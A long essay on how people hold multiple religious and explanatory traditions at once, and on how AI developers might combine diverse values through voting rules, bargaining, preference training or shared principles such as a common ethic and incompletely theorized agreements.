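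The separation of Shinto and Buddhism divided buildings, titles and clergy, but it changed households much less. Most kept visiting shrines for festivals and temples for funerals. Jan Van Bragt, a scholar of Japanese religion, later reported that 79 percent of Japanese people identified with Shinto and 75 percent with Buddhism, and he called the arrangement a division of labor. But according to Mark Mullins, only about a third of Japanese people say they have a personal faith. Dividing rites between two institutions is easier when neither requires people to profess a creed. A Muslim or an evangelical Christian who consults an AI may belong to a tradition that does require this, and the Japanese example offers that person little help.

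### Two explanations of one illness

The contradiction can also lie within one person's beliefs. The Azande of central Africa know that termites eat through the supports of a granary. When a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade, the Azande also ask why it fell on those people at that moment, and their answer is witchcraft. *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (Legare, Evans and colleagues, 2012) opens with this example from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. It argues that people everywhere use both natural and supernatural explanations, often for the same event.

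Their most detailed evidence comes from experiments on AIDS that Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman published in 2008. In two studies, 366 people from two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa heard short stories about characters with AIDS. The participants were 5, 7, 11 or 15 years old, or adults. For each story they could accept or reject each of several explanations separately, so accepting a biological cause did not commit them to rejecting witchcraft. Biological explanations were widely accepted at every age. Witchcraft was also accepted for at least one story by 47 percent of the 5-year-olds, 59 percent of the 7-year-olds, 47 percent of the 11-year-olds, 34 percent of the 15-year-olds and all of the adults.

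The adults did not have the lowest figure, as they should have if education simply replaced supernatural beliefs. Legare and colleagues suggest that AIDS lessons at school temporarily reduce witchcraft explanations, which return once people have been out of school for some years. But the adults also belonged to an older generation than the teenagers, and comparing age groups at one time cannot separate the effect of growing older from that of having grown up earlier. "At least one story" is also a lenient criterion, and people can agree with an explanation a researcher offers more easily than they can think of it themselves.

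A third study dealt with part of this problem by having adolescents and adults explain the cases in their own words. Some of the stories mentioned biological risks, some mentioned behavior thought to provoke witches, such as stinginess or jealousy, and others mentioned both or neither. With neither cue, people usually gave biological explanations. After hearing about stinginess or jealousy, they mostly cited witchcraft.

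The participants connected the two explanations in three ways, and one person could use more than one of them.

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Used at least once by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | Applies each explanation to a different thing | Witchcraft causes a disease that only looks like AIDS | 26% |
| Loose combination | Names both causes without relating them | It was witchcraft and unprotected sex | 57% |
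| Integrated account | Gives each cause a place in one chain | A witch put an infected person in the victim's path | 38% |

The same patterns appear in beliefs about where species came from. About 30 percent of adolescents and adults in Evans's American studies said that humans were created and other species evolved, applying each explanation to different species. Many theologians prefer an integrated account, in which God set up the natural laws by which species evolve. A visitor to a natural history museum, asked about human origins, answered "a bit of both perhaps".

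An integrated account resolves the contradiction most completely, but it subordinates one explanation to the other. In the South African examples, sex explains how the virus reached the victim, and the witch explains why it happened. A doctor who accepted the explanation of transmission would still reject the account as a whole. Loose combination, the most common pattern, is harder for an AI that tries to answer from the user's point of view, because the user may never have worked out how the two causes fit together. An AI that supplies the connection is adding to the user's beliefs.

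Researchers know little about when people choose one pattern over another, as *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* points out. A natural and a supernatural cause may also be easier to combine than two religions, because one can explain how something happened and the other why. Two religions can give conflicting answers to the same question, such as whether death leads to rebirth or to a single final judgment.

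### Pictures that were supposed to switch cultures

If people keep two traditions separate in their minds, a reminder of one might be enough to make them think in its terms. Ying-yi Hong and colleagues tested this idea in Hong Kong in 1997, and in 2000 they based a general account of bicultural minds on such experiments. They assumed that students there had absorbed both Chinese and Western culture. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to explain behavior by internal causes and Chinese people by outside pressure. Some students saw eight pictures such as the Great Wall and a dragon, others saw Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, and a third group saw neutral pictures such as clouds. All of them then saw a drawing of one fish swimming ahead of a school and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether it was leading the others or being chased by them.

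The average rating for "leading" was 7.22 after the American pictures, 6.74 after the neutral ones and 6.28 after the Chinese ones. This was the predicted order. The study became a model for many others, partly because it seemed to let researchers assign a culture to people at random.

In *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) registered their predictions and then repeated the experiment six times, with a total of 2,671 people. They tested students, adults over 30 and the general public, using materials in English and Chinese. In the later experiments they chose a fish picture that made the contrast between individual and group more obvious, because earlier work had suggested that the effect depends on this. None of the six experiments reproduced the effect. The original difference between the Chinese and American groups was 0.38 standard deviations. The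 combined difference in the new experiments was 0.04 in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the most likely reason is that Hong Kong has changed. Chinese identity has weakened there, especially among the young, and people in every group now rate the fish as a leader more strongly than the students of the 1990s did. They think the original finding is unlikely to have been a false positive, because other teams had obtained similar results. They admit that their explanation is speculative, and it doesn't easily explain why the pictures also had no effect on participants over 30, some of whom grew up in the Hong Kong of the original study. A false positive could also produce a large effect in a small early study that disappears in bigger ones. Meanwhile, *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* extends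 the theory to a population that the early researchers had used as the Chinese side of the comparison.

The failed replications do not undermine the ethnography. A worshipper who closes the shutters and walks to the veranda deliberately changes language, music, posture and company. The experiments tested whether a few pictures could change how someone thinks without any such decision. An AI developer should likewise be wary of assuming that a passing cue, such as a mention of Ramadan, switches a user to one set of standards.

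### Who keeps the boundaries, and at what cost

Research on coexisting explanations has largely left out their social causes and consequences, according to *The coexistence problem in psychology, anthropology, and evolutionary theory* (2011). The case studies show some of them. In each place somebody has to maintain the arrangement, and the work is shared unevenly. The Javanese speaker must know which names to leave out, and guests with strong convictions must keep them to themselves for the evening. In São Luís, nobody asked Catholics to keep an African altar, but the worshippers had to leave their shutters open so that neighbors could see the Catholic half of their religion, because the society around them associated possession with Satan.

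Switching between traditions can also count against a person. Many people in the United States and Canada expect a sincere person to behave the same way everywhere. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, which examined bicultural people in those countries, argues that moving between cultural frames makes them seem less authentic, both to themselves and to others. A household in Japan that uses both a shrine and a temple doesn't face this suspicion, because everyone around it does the same.

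When an authority insists on one explanation, people do not necessarily give up the other. South African health campaigns taught that witchcraft does not cause AIDS. Some people believe that witches send a separate disease, which doctors mistake for AIDS. Legare and colleagues suggest that this belief is partly a reaction to the campaigns. It let people accept everything the campaigns said about AIDS and still blame witchcraft for cases that were "not really" AIDS. This may well be worse for their health than the earlier belief that both causes were at work, which still gave them a reason to see a doctor. The campaigns were still right that a virus causes AIDS, and an AI asked about the cause should say so.

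In Java, the pressure on syncretism came from neighbors. A speech that avoids every controversial name works only while nobody insists on hearing one, and Beatty expected the advance of a stricter Islam to cause deep anxiety. He thought the Javanese would have to rethink their syncretism if they wanted to avoid communal strife.

Members of the weaker tradition can also demand a single answer. In 1983 five prominent Candomblé priestesses in Salvador signed a manifesto against syncretism. They argued that matching orixás with saints had been a valid way to survive slavery but was no longer justified. Priests who agreed removed the saints' images from their houses and criticized the custom of taking new initiates to Mass. Some held farewell ceremonies to expel the caboclos, whom they now regarded as foreign to African religion. Hofbauer reports that some initiates would not give up the seventh-day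 Mass for their dead, and some stayed devoted to a saint or a caboclo without telling their leader, so they now had to keep practices separate within their own religion.

The reformers' ancestors had not chosen the terms on which they met Catholicism, and the reformers wanted to restore a dignity that slavery had taken from their religion. But the purity they sought was hard to define. The anthropologist Beatriz Góis Dantas found that shaving an initiate's head, secluding her and pouring sacrificial blood over her head were marks of African orthodoxy in Bahia, while people in Laranjeiras, a town in the neighboring state of Sergipe, took the same acts as signs of mixture. Dantas concluded that houses used "purity" to mark their differences and pursue their rivalries, and that anthropologists had turned one side's claim into a scientific category. Lorand Matory answered that her account gave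 too little credit to Black religious leaders, who had built the idea of purity themselves through contacts across the Atlantic.

The label had practical consequences in either case. At a congress in Recife in 1934, scholars and religious leaders proposed one house's calendar of feasts as a model, partly so that the police could tell respectable African religion from the mixed kind. This helped protect some houses from persecution but left others more exposed.

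The Casa das Minas gained prestige by admitting only its own voduns, which de Laveleye attributes more to a deliberate stand than to isolation. It stopped initiations in 1914, so its initiates died without successors. In 1995 Ferretti objected to Bastide's description of the house as a "preserved" religion, like food in a jar. By 2012 he thought the phrase reasonable, because the house was close to extinction. But it still held its Catholic feasts, which Bastide had ignored or played down, and the feast of the Holy Spirit had grown.

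## The case for blending by weights and votes

The worshippers in São Luís could honor a saint and a vodun on the same evening because their house had separate spaces for them, a front room and a veranda. An AI agent that plans one menu or arranges one funeral can't separate values this way, because everyone affected has to live with the same result. If the agent doesn't combine their values by a stated rule, it will still favor somebody's, perhaps because of a default setting or because one side wrote the instructions.

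The main reason to blend by weights and votes is that people who have to live with a decision have a claim to influence it, and a rule gives each of them a definite amount of influence. A critic who knows the weights and scores can recompute the result, see which group lost and by how much, and argue for different weights. Nobody has to believe that the religions agree. Wei Yuansong had to decide that compassion was the point of Buddhism before he could do away with its monks, whereas a vote can count a monk's attachment to his monastery as strongly as he reports it. The groups also don't have to agree on any wording, as they would if they used shared principles.

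A stated rule would also replace an unstated one, since preference training already works much like a vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training on pooled judgments as following an implicit aggregation rule. (An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several rankings or scores into one choice.)

### Four rules and a prayer room

Suppose an AI agent has to choose one of three layouts, X, Y and Z, for a hospital's only prayer room. Three religious groups share the room. Group A makes up half of its users, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the hospital weights them accordingly. Each group scores each layout from 0 to 100. If w_i is the weight of group i and u_i(y) is its score for layout y, the agent could use any of these rules:

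- **Weighted sum.** As in Altman's average, choose the layout with the highest sum of w_i × u_i(y).
- **Borda count.** Let r_i(y) be the number of layouts that group i ranks below y. Choose the layout with the highest sum of w_i × r_i(y).
- **Max-min.** Find the lowest score that any group gives each layout, and choose the layout for which this lowest score is highest.
- **Nash bargaining.** Let d_i be what group i gets if the groups fail to agree, here 0. Choose the layout with the highest product of (u_i(y) − d_i)^w_i over all groups.

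| Layout | A (0.5) | B (0.3) | C (0.2) | Weighted sum | Borda count | Lowest score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | **50** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 40 | 30 | 100 | 49 | **1.2** | **30** | **44.1** |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 20 | 34 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

X wins the weighted sum by one point, although both B and C give it zero. Y wins under the other three rules.

Suppose B doubles all its scores, either because it uses smaller units or because it has learned to exaggerate. The sum for Y rises to 58 and the sum for Z to 64, so Z wins. The Borda counts stay the same because B still ranks the layouts in the same order. Every Nash product grows by the same factor, so Y still has the highest. The weighted sum therefore needs a shared unit, as Altman's average did. Max-min needs one too, because it treats 30 of B's points as less than 40 of A's, although in this example Y wins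 both before and after the doubling.

B can also change the result with a smaller lie. If it raises only its score for Y, from 30 to 40, the sum for Y becomes 52 and Y beats X. B prefers Z, but Z was not going to win, and B likes Y better than X. Under the weighted sum, a group that knows roughly how the others will score has a reason to misreport its scores this way, and the other groups have a reason to misreport theirs in response.

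Max-min protects the group that a decision hurts most, but it ignores the weights, so a congregation of three people has as much say as half the hospital. Any group can also veto a layout by scoring it at zero, and with enough groups, every layout may get a zero from at least one. The funeral has this problem with only two sides. If each side gives the other's rite a zero, burial and cremation tie at zero, and the rule cannot choose between them.

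### Arrow's theorem

A few researchers had already connected AI training with social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, but the organized call to use it came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers were making collective choices without the tools to make them. They wanted developers to decide openly who judges a model's answers, what form the judgments take and how to combine them. They pointed to the methods governments use to select citizens' assemblies as a way to choose the judges.

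They also showed how much the winner depends on the voting rule. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, here called P, Q and R. Four voters rank them PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP. R wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for Q and 20 for P. P wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time, and here the majorities form a cycle: P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. The method drops the narrowest majority, P over Q, so Q wins. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the ballots can therefore decide which option wins.

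Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of combining rankings would remove the difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options and the rule has to meet four conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everyone does.
- It orders any two options only by how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

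The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, whatever anyone else wants.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the prayer room has a fourth possible layout, a slightly shabbier copy of X that every group ranks just below X. The copy gives X an extra point from all three groups, but Y gains one only from B and C, because A prefers the copy to Y. The counts are now 2.0 for X, 1.7 for Y and 1.3 for Z, so X wins even though no group has changed its ranking of X and Y. Deciding every pair by majority preserves independence but can produce cycles, as the 23 ballots show.

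The other three rules use scores, so they work with more information than the theorem allows. They still fail independence as Arrow stated it. When B doubled its scores, the weighted sum switched from favoring X to favoring Y, although no group's ranking had changed. If the groups fix their scores in advance, adding a shabby copy of X does not affect the order of X and Y under the weighted sum or max-min. If each group rescales its scores so that the best available layout gets 100 and the worst gets 0, adding an option can change that order. The Nash product has a similar weakness when d_i is each group's score for the worst available option, because adding a terrible layout changes d_i and may change the winner.

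Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the theorem that combining rankings without dictators or vetoes requires weakening independence, and that many reasonable rules then remain. A developer still has to defend choosing one of them, because the mathematics does not require any particular rule.

### Preference training as a vote

Ordinary preference training already uses one of these rules. It usually starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for how people choose between two answers. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the chance that a rater prefers a is

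P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one, and if one scores a point higher, the chance of choosing it is 73 percent. The developer finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices and trains the chatbot toward answers that score highly. Because the formula has only one score per answer, a disagreement about divorce can only count as noise.

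Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters really disagree. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but does not appear in the data, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They proved that the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives when a randomly chosen rater judges.

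*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can improve the match with the data. This happens only when the average win rate the formula predicts for the answer equals its average win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer any score.

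Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of the customers are well off and prefer other content, leaving the grant out wins about 80 percent of the comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out. This slightly pleases the majority and may keep poorer students from learning how they could pay for college. Critics of blending often fear this kind of majority domination. Under the weighted sum, the chatbot would include the grant, because the poorer students gain far more than the others lose. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

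The majority's first choice does not always win under a Borda count. In the prayer room case, half the users wanted X, but the compromise won. Halpern and colleagues explain that the count favors broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, which critics see as a bias toward blandness. With only two options, however, such as burial and cremation, there is no compromise, and the Borda count is a simple majority vote.

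Many developers strengthen the majority further by replacing the raters' separate judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores, so that 51 percent counts the same as 99 percent. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) object that this suppresses minority values. They instead sort the judgments into value groups, for example by the reasons that raters give, and train the model to predict each group's judgments accurately. Developers need something like this before they can apply max-min or Nash bargaining, since both rules require a separate score from each group. One such method, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a chatbot to raise the score of the worst-off group.

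Adding paraphrases of one answer, like adding the shabby copy of X, can change how the other answers rank, and a language model easily produces twenty of them. Procaccia and colleagues designed a correction, described by Halpern and colleagues, that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. The correction requires someone to define closeness, and people may disagree about the definition. If two rulings on fasting differ by one word, an engineer may treat them as paraphrases even though a jurist considers that word decisive.

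Real systems can also fall short of the Borda count. A reward model, the network that assigns the scores, cannot score each answer independently, because it has to generalize to answers that no rater has seen. Ge and colleagues proved that it may then rank an answer below one that every rater liked less, an error that every standard voting rule avoids. This can happen because the network uses one set of parameters for all comparisons, and parameters that fit most comparisons well can still reverse a unanimous preference.

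#### Raters who misreport

People may lie about their preferences under a Borda count, just as B did under the weighted sum. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who care about the final model have an incentive to do so. Hired raters with no stake may not bother, but a religious community that a company invites to help shape a model would have a stake and could organize.

There are defenses against lying, but they have drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying, and its main example is random dictatorship. The developer draws one participant at random and follows that person's ranking. Participants have no reason to lie, because their ranking matters only if they are drawn. In the prayer room example, X would have a 50 percent chance of winning, Z 30 percent and Y 20 percent.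 But a compromise that is nobody's first choice would never win. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a less drastic remedy, which estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. A rater already on one side of the median cannot move it by exaggerating further in the same direction.

#### Finding the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a method for detecting hidden disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without labeling which judgments were which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so for 4 percent, but it was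 useless for judging helpfulness.

The new method can rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which is similar to max-min. The best version preferred the harmful answer for 13 percent of the prompts and judged helpfulness nearly as well as the ordinary model, with 66 percent accuracy against 68. The range also showed that the mixed data contained more disagreement than either half. This experiment used two standards that the dataset's creators had deliberately separated. Disagreement among many religions would be harder to interpret, but a wide range of scores could at least help a developer find questions where a single score hides disagreement.

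### What the average loses

Preference training may not maximize the average benefit to users, even when that is the only goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone are not enough to rank answers by average utility, meaning how good they are for people on average. For example, burial and cremation would each win half of the comparisons if everyone were indifferent between them, but also if half the population found burial unbearable and the other half found cremation unbearable.

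Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much a method can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the benefit they could have had. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably users choose the answer they prefer.

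If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 1, a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 27 percent of the time, and the limit is 1.08. At β = 5, that happens less than 1 percent of the time, and the limit is 2.53. More reliable raters therefore make the guarantee worse. When people choose noisily, the share who choose an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. When they almost never make mistakes, moderate and desperate preferences produce nearly the same evidence.

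For large β, the distortion of ordinary preference training is at least about twice this limit. It can be far worse in practice, because developers also keep the trained model close to the original so that it does not drift into strange text. Gölz and colleagues showed that with this restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even be unbounded, depending on how the developer picks the pairs of answers.

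Nash learning from human feedback, which is different from Nash bargaining, reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes, rather than assigning scores. This also lets it handle cycles, which a single score cannot represent. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), earlier work found that cycles become almost certain under general preferences as the number of raters grows. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always gives that answer, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

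*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, one of the original three authors, gave a more favorable account of ordinary training. It traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model tends to give before preference training. The loss grows with the size of the mismatch, and when there is none, a version of preference training that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. So a developer can avoid the worst losses by having raters compare the model's own answers.

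Low distortion guarantees only a good average. A method could reach the ideal value of 1 and still leave a small religion with nothing. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under mild conditions, reveal enough about the different types of rater to pursue fairer goals, including maximizing Nash's product. Collecting the second comparison should take relatively little effort.

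*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, as Catholics and vegetarians do. The method lets the model give different answers to users in different groups. It was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93 percent of what the best single policy for it would have delivered, instead of 78 percent.

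Religions are harder than coffee for at least one mathematical reason. The error for a group depends on how many of its members the developer samples. If a religion has one follower among every thousand users, 100,000 comparisons include only about 100 from that religion. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. It helps most where different people can receive different answers, which is not possible for the prayer room. Where it is possible, blending happens within each group, and the differences between groups remain.

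A developer must also decide when to apply the weights. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), training a model on one set of weights works well when the goal is stable but makes the model less useful to someone who later wants different ones. If the hospital's agent had learned to favor group A's taste, it might never propose layout Y. If the agent instead generated many layouts and then applied the hospital's weights, the hospital could change those weights next year. The three groups could also read the calculation, so the case for inspection is much stronger than it is for weights built into a trained network.

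### A parliament and a bargain

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem within a single person. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act, and may give each theory some credence, or degree of confidence that it is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea that such a person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

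In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30 percent to a view that includes pigs but not clams, 10 percent to a view that includes all animals, and 20 percent to a rule against ever eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, even though she gives 60 percent credence to views on which eating it is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because few delegates like it best but none strongly objects to it.

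The voting method is meant to produce such compromises. Delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority can no longer ignore a minority, because every vote for an option the majority hates makes that option more likely. Both sides then gain by agreeing on an option each finds almost as good as its favorite.

This works less well in the prayer room. If all 100 delegates vote for their own group's favorite, the lottery gives A an expected score of 58, B 36 and C 26. Y would give A only 40 and B only 30, so both refuse it. No mixture of the three layouts would be better for everyone than the lottery, and with nothing else to trade, the negotiations fail. Newberry and Ord let the delegates believe the lottery will be held, but then choose the option with the most votes, which is X, because a lottery might select an option that almost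 everyone rejects. If Y had been worth 70 to A and 60 to B, both would have accepted it. The parliament protects minorities when a good enough compromise exists, and otherwise the largest group wins.

Newberry and Ord are aware that the delegates can be deceived about the lottery because they are imaginary. They add that one could also simply stipulate that the delegates don't vote strategically. Real congregations would notice after the first vote that the lottery never takes place. A developer who applies the model to a population also has to replace credence with something else, such as a group's share of users. That share differs from credence because a religion doesn't become more likely to be true when more of its members sign up.

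Newberry and Ord regard cycles as the approach's major theoretical defect. With three equally strong theories, the parliament may choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P when it votes on two options at a time. Deciding issues one at a time can also produce a series of choices that is worse than another series by every theory's standards. Settling all decisions in a single bargain would avoid this, but nobody could carry it out.

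In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) formalize the negotiation as a bargain between moral theories. They choose the option with the highest Nash product, using credences as the weights. Splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5, where x is the theory's gain from the bargain. This partly answers the worry about how many religious traditions there are. A developer who counts one church as two does not increase its power, as long as the two halves share its original weight.

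They also allow lotteries between the options, which changes the result for the prayer room. The best choice is then a lottery that picks Y about 60 percent of the time, X 26 percent and Z 14 percent. This raises the Nash product from 44.1 to 45.8. The expected scores are 50 for A, 32 for B and 63 for C, so A and B do better than they would if Y were certain, and C does worse.

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, the d_i in the formula. Real negotiators know roughly what will happen if talks fail, but moral theories do not negotiate, so someone has to stipulate it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available outcome for each theory, the random dictatorship, or doing nothing. They prove that if the disagreement point is the worst outcome and there are only two options, the Nash solution is a lottery with the weights as probabilities. If a family gives burial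 a weight of 0.6 and cremation 0.4, the agent would choose between them at random with those probabilities.

Many relatives would find drawing lots grotesque, though it gives the smaller side a chance that a majority vote would not. Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point is worse in this case. The formula favors parties that lose less when talks fail, so relatives whose religion requires a prompt burial would get a smaller chance of one because delay hurts them more. If the dispute is over money, a family or a company can divide it instead of drawing lots. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that some philanthropists already split billions of dollars among causes in rough proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them.

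The main alternative to the parliament and the bargain is the weighted sum, with credences as weights. Critics say it is prone to fanaticism because a theory with tiny credence can determine the decision if its stakes are enormous. A religion with a doctrine of eternal punishment could likewise dominate a developer's average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the Nash product somewhat less prone to this, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't affect the result. In 2019 they still tentatively judged at least one version of the weighted sum to be better overall, but in the final paper, published in 2024, they call it an open question whether the weighted sum or the Nash product is better.

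## The case for blending through shared principles

Supporters of shared principles think that the people who live with a blend of value systems should be able to accept it and defend it to one another. They think a developer's calculation, whether it uses weights or votes, cannot guarantee this. For example, a relative who loses a vote over burial or cremation can check the arithmetic and still see no reason to accept the result.

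People who agree on a principle have a reason to keep to it when the relative sizes of their groups change. A principle also covers cases that nobody has scored. An agent with a rule against serving guests food that their religion forbids can apply it to a guest who joins the dinner at the last minute, whereas an agent that maximizes a weighted sum has to collect that guest's scores first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers and the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters.

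People can reach this kind of agreement by finding principles they share, finding one act that satisfies everyone's rules, or settling on wording that each side affirms for its own reasons.

### A common core

The best-known attempt to write down shared principles is the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993), which religious leaders signed in Chicago. The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng drafted it with input from nearly 200 scholars, and 143 leaders signed, according to an introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993). It begins with the demand that everyone treat every human being humanely, adds the golden rule, and derives four directives against killing, stealing, lying and sexual immorality. Each directive also has a positive form, such as respect for life or truthful speech. The signers affirmed all this "each on the basis of our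 own religious or ethical grounds".

The delegates reached agreement partly by leaving things out. The text never mentions God, because that would have excluded Buddhists, and it avoids the Catholic ban on artificial birth control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting of World Religions Leads to Ethics Rules* reported at the time. Some delegates still complained that the document should be less Western. The signatures bound only the signers, not their religious bodies. McCann's *Toward a Global Ethic* defends the document's relevance in Asia while acknowledging that a Swiss theologian wrote it for a meeting in Chicago.

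The declaration describes itself as a minimal consensus, but parts of it are demanding. It calls for disarmament and says people must resist the domination of one sex over the other wherever anyone preaches it, "even in the name of religious conviction". Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago signed the declaration, although his church ordains only men. Presumably he did not regard the male priesthood as domination, but another signer could have read the same sentence as condemning it.

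### One act that satisfies every rule

Muslim jurists have a way of acting under disagreement that needs no common principles, called *khuruj min al-khilaf* ("leaving the disagreement"). The four Sunni schools of law differ over many details of worship, including how much of the head a person must wipe when washing before prayer. Shafi'i jurists accept wiping a small part, Hanafi jurists require about a quarter and Maliki jurists require all of it. Someone who wipes the whole head satisfies all three requirements without deciding which is right, and many jurists recommend doing so.

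This works because the strictest rule includes the others. Al-Suyuti, an Egyptian jurist who died in 1505, saw that this is often not the case, so he attached conditions. One was that avoiding one disagreement must not create another. His example was the *witr*, a night prayer made up of units. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, wanted worshippers to join the units together, but some other scholars did not allow it. No way of praying satisfies both, so al-Suyuti set Abu Hanifa's view aside. He also declined to accommodate opinions that rested on weak evidence or contradicted an established practice of the Prophet. Applying these conditions still requires someone to judge which opinions count.

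A vegetarian meal without onions or root vegetables, from a suitable kitchen, may satisfy every guest's dietary law, so the mixed dinner resembles the wiping of the head. The funeral is more like the night prayer, because one side requires what the other forbids.

Jurists also warn against a superficially similar practice, *talfiq*, which combines rules from different schools. Hanafis hold that bleeding ends a person's ritual purity but that touching one's wife does not, and Shafi'is hold the reverse. If a man bleeds and touches his wife, then follows the more lenient school on each point, he will pray in a state that both schools consider impure. An agent could make the same mistake with the menu. Islamic law permits beef, and the Hindu guests' rules do not require halal slaughter, so the agent could buy non-halal beef, which neither the Muslim nor the Hindu guests can eat.

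Satisfying every rule restricts the people whose own rules are looser. Giving up meat for one dinner is a small courtesy, but if an AI applied this method to everything it did, everyone would in effect be bound by the strictest tradition's rule on each question.

### Agreement without a shared reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how judges who disagree deeply about morality can still decide cases together. They reach "incompletely theorized agreements," in which they agree on who wins the case and on a narrow reason for it, but leave the deeper justification open. Outside the courts, people can support a law that protects endangered species without agreeing on why. Some feel a duty to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. Sunstein thinks such agreements also show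 respect, because people can settle a practical question without attacking each other's deepest commitments.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move toward the particular case, rather than follow the instinct to look for more general common ground. A Catholic and a secular doctor may never agree about who owns a life, but they may well agree that a dying person in pain should get better pain relief and that relatives must not press anyone to die. If a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, an AI could describe these points of agreement without pretending that they answer the question.

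The political philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same basic principles of justice, each from within their own outlook. Sunstein notes that Rawls was mainly interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree on particulars, the reverse of Sunstein's own main case.

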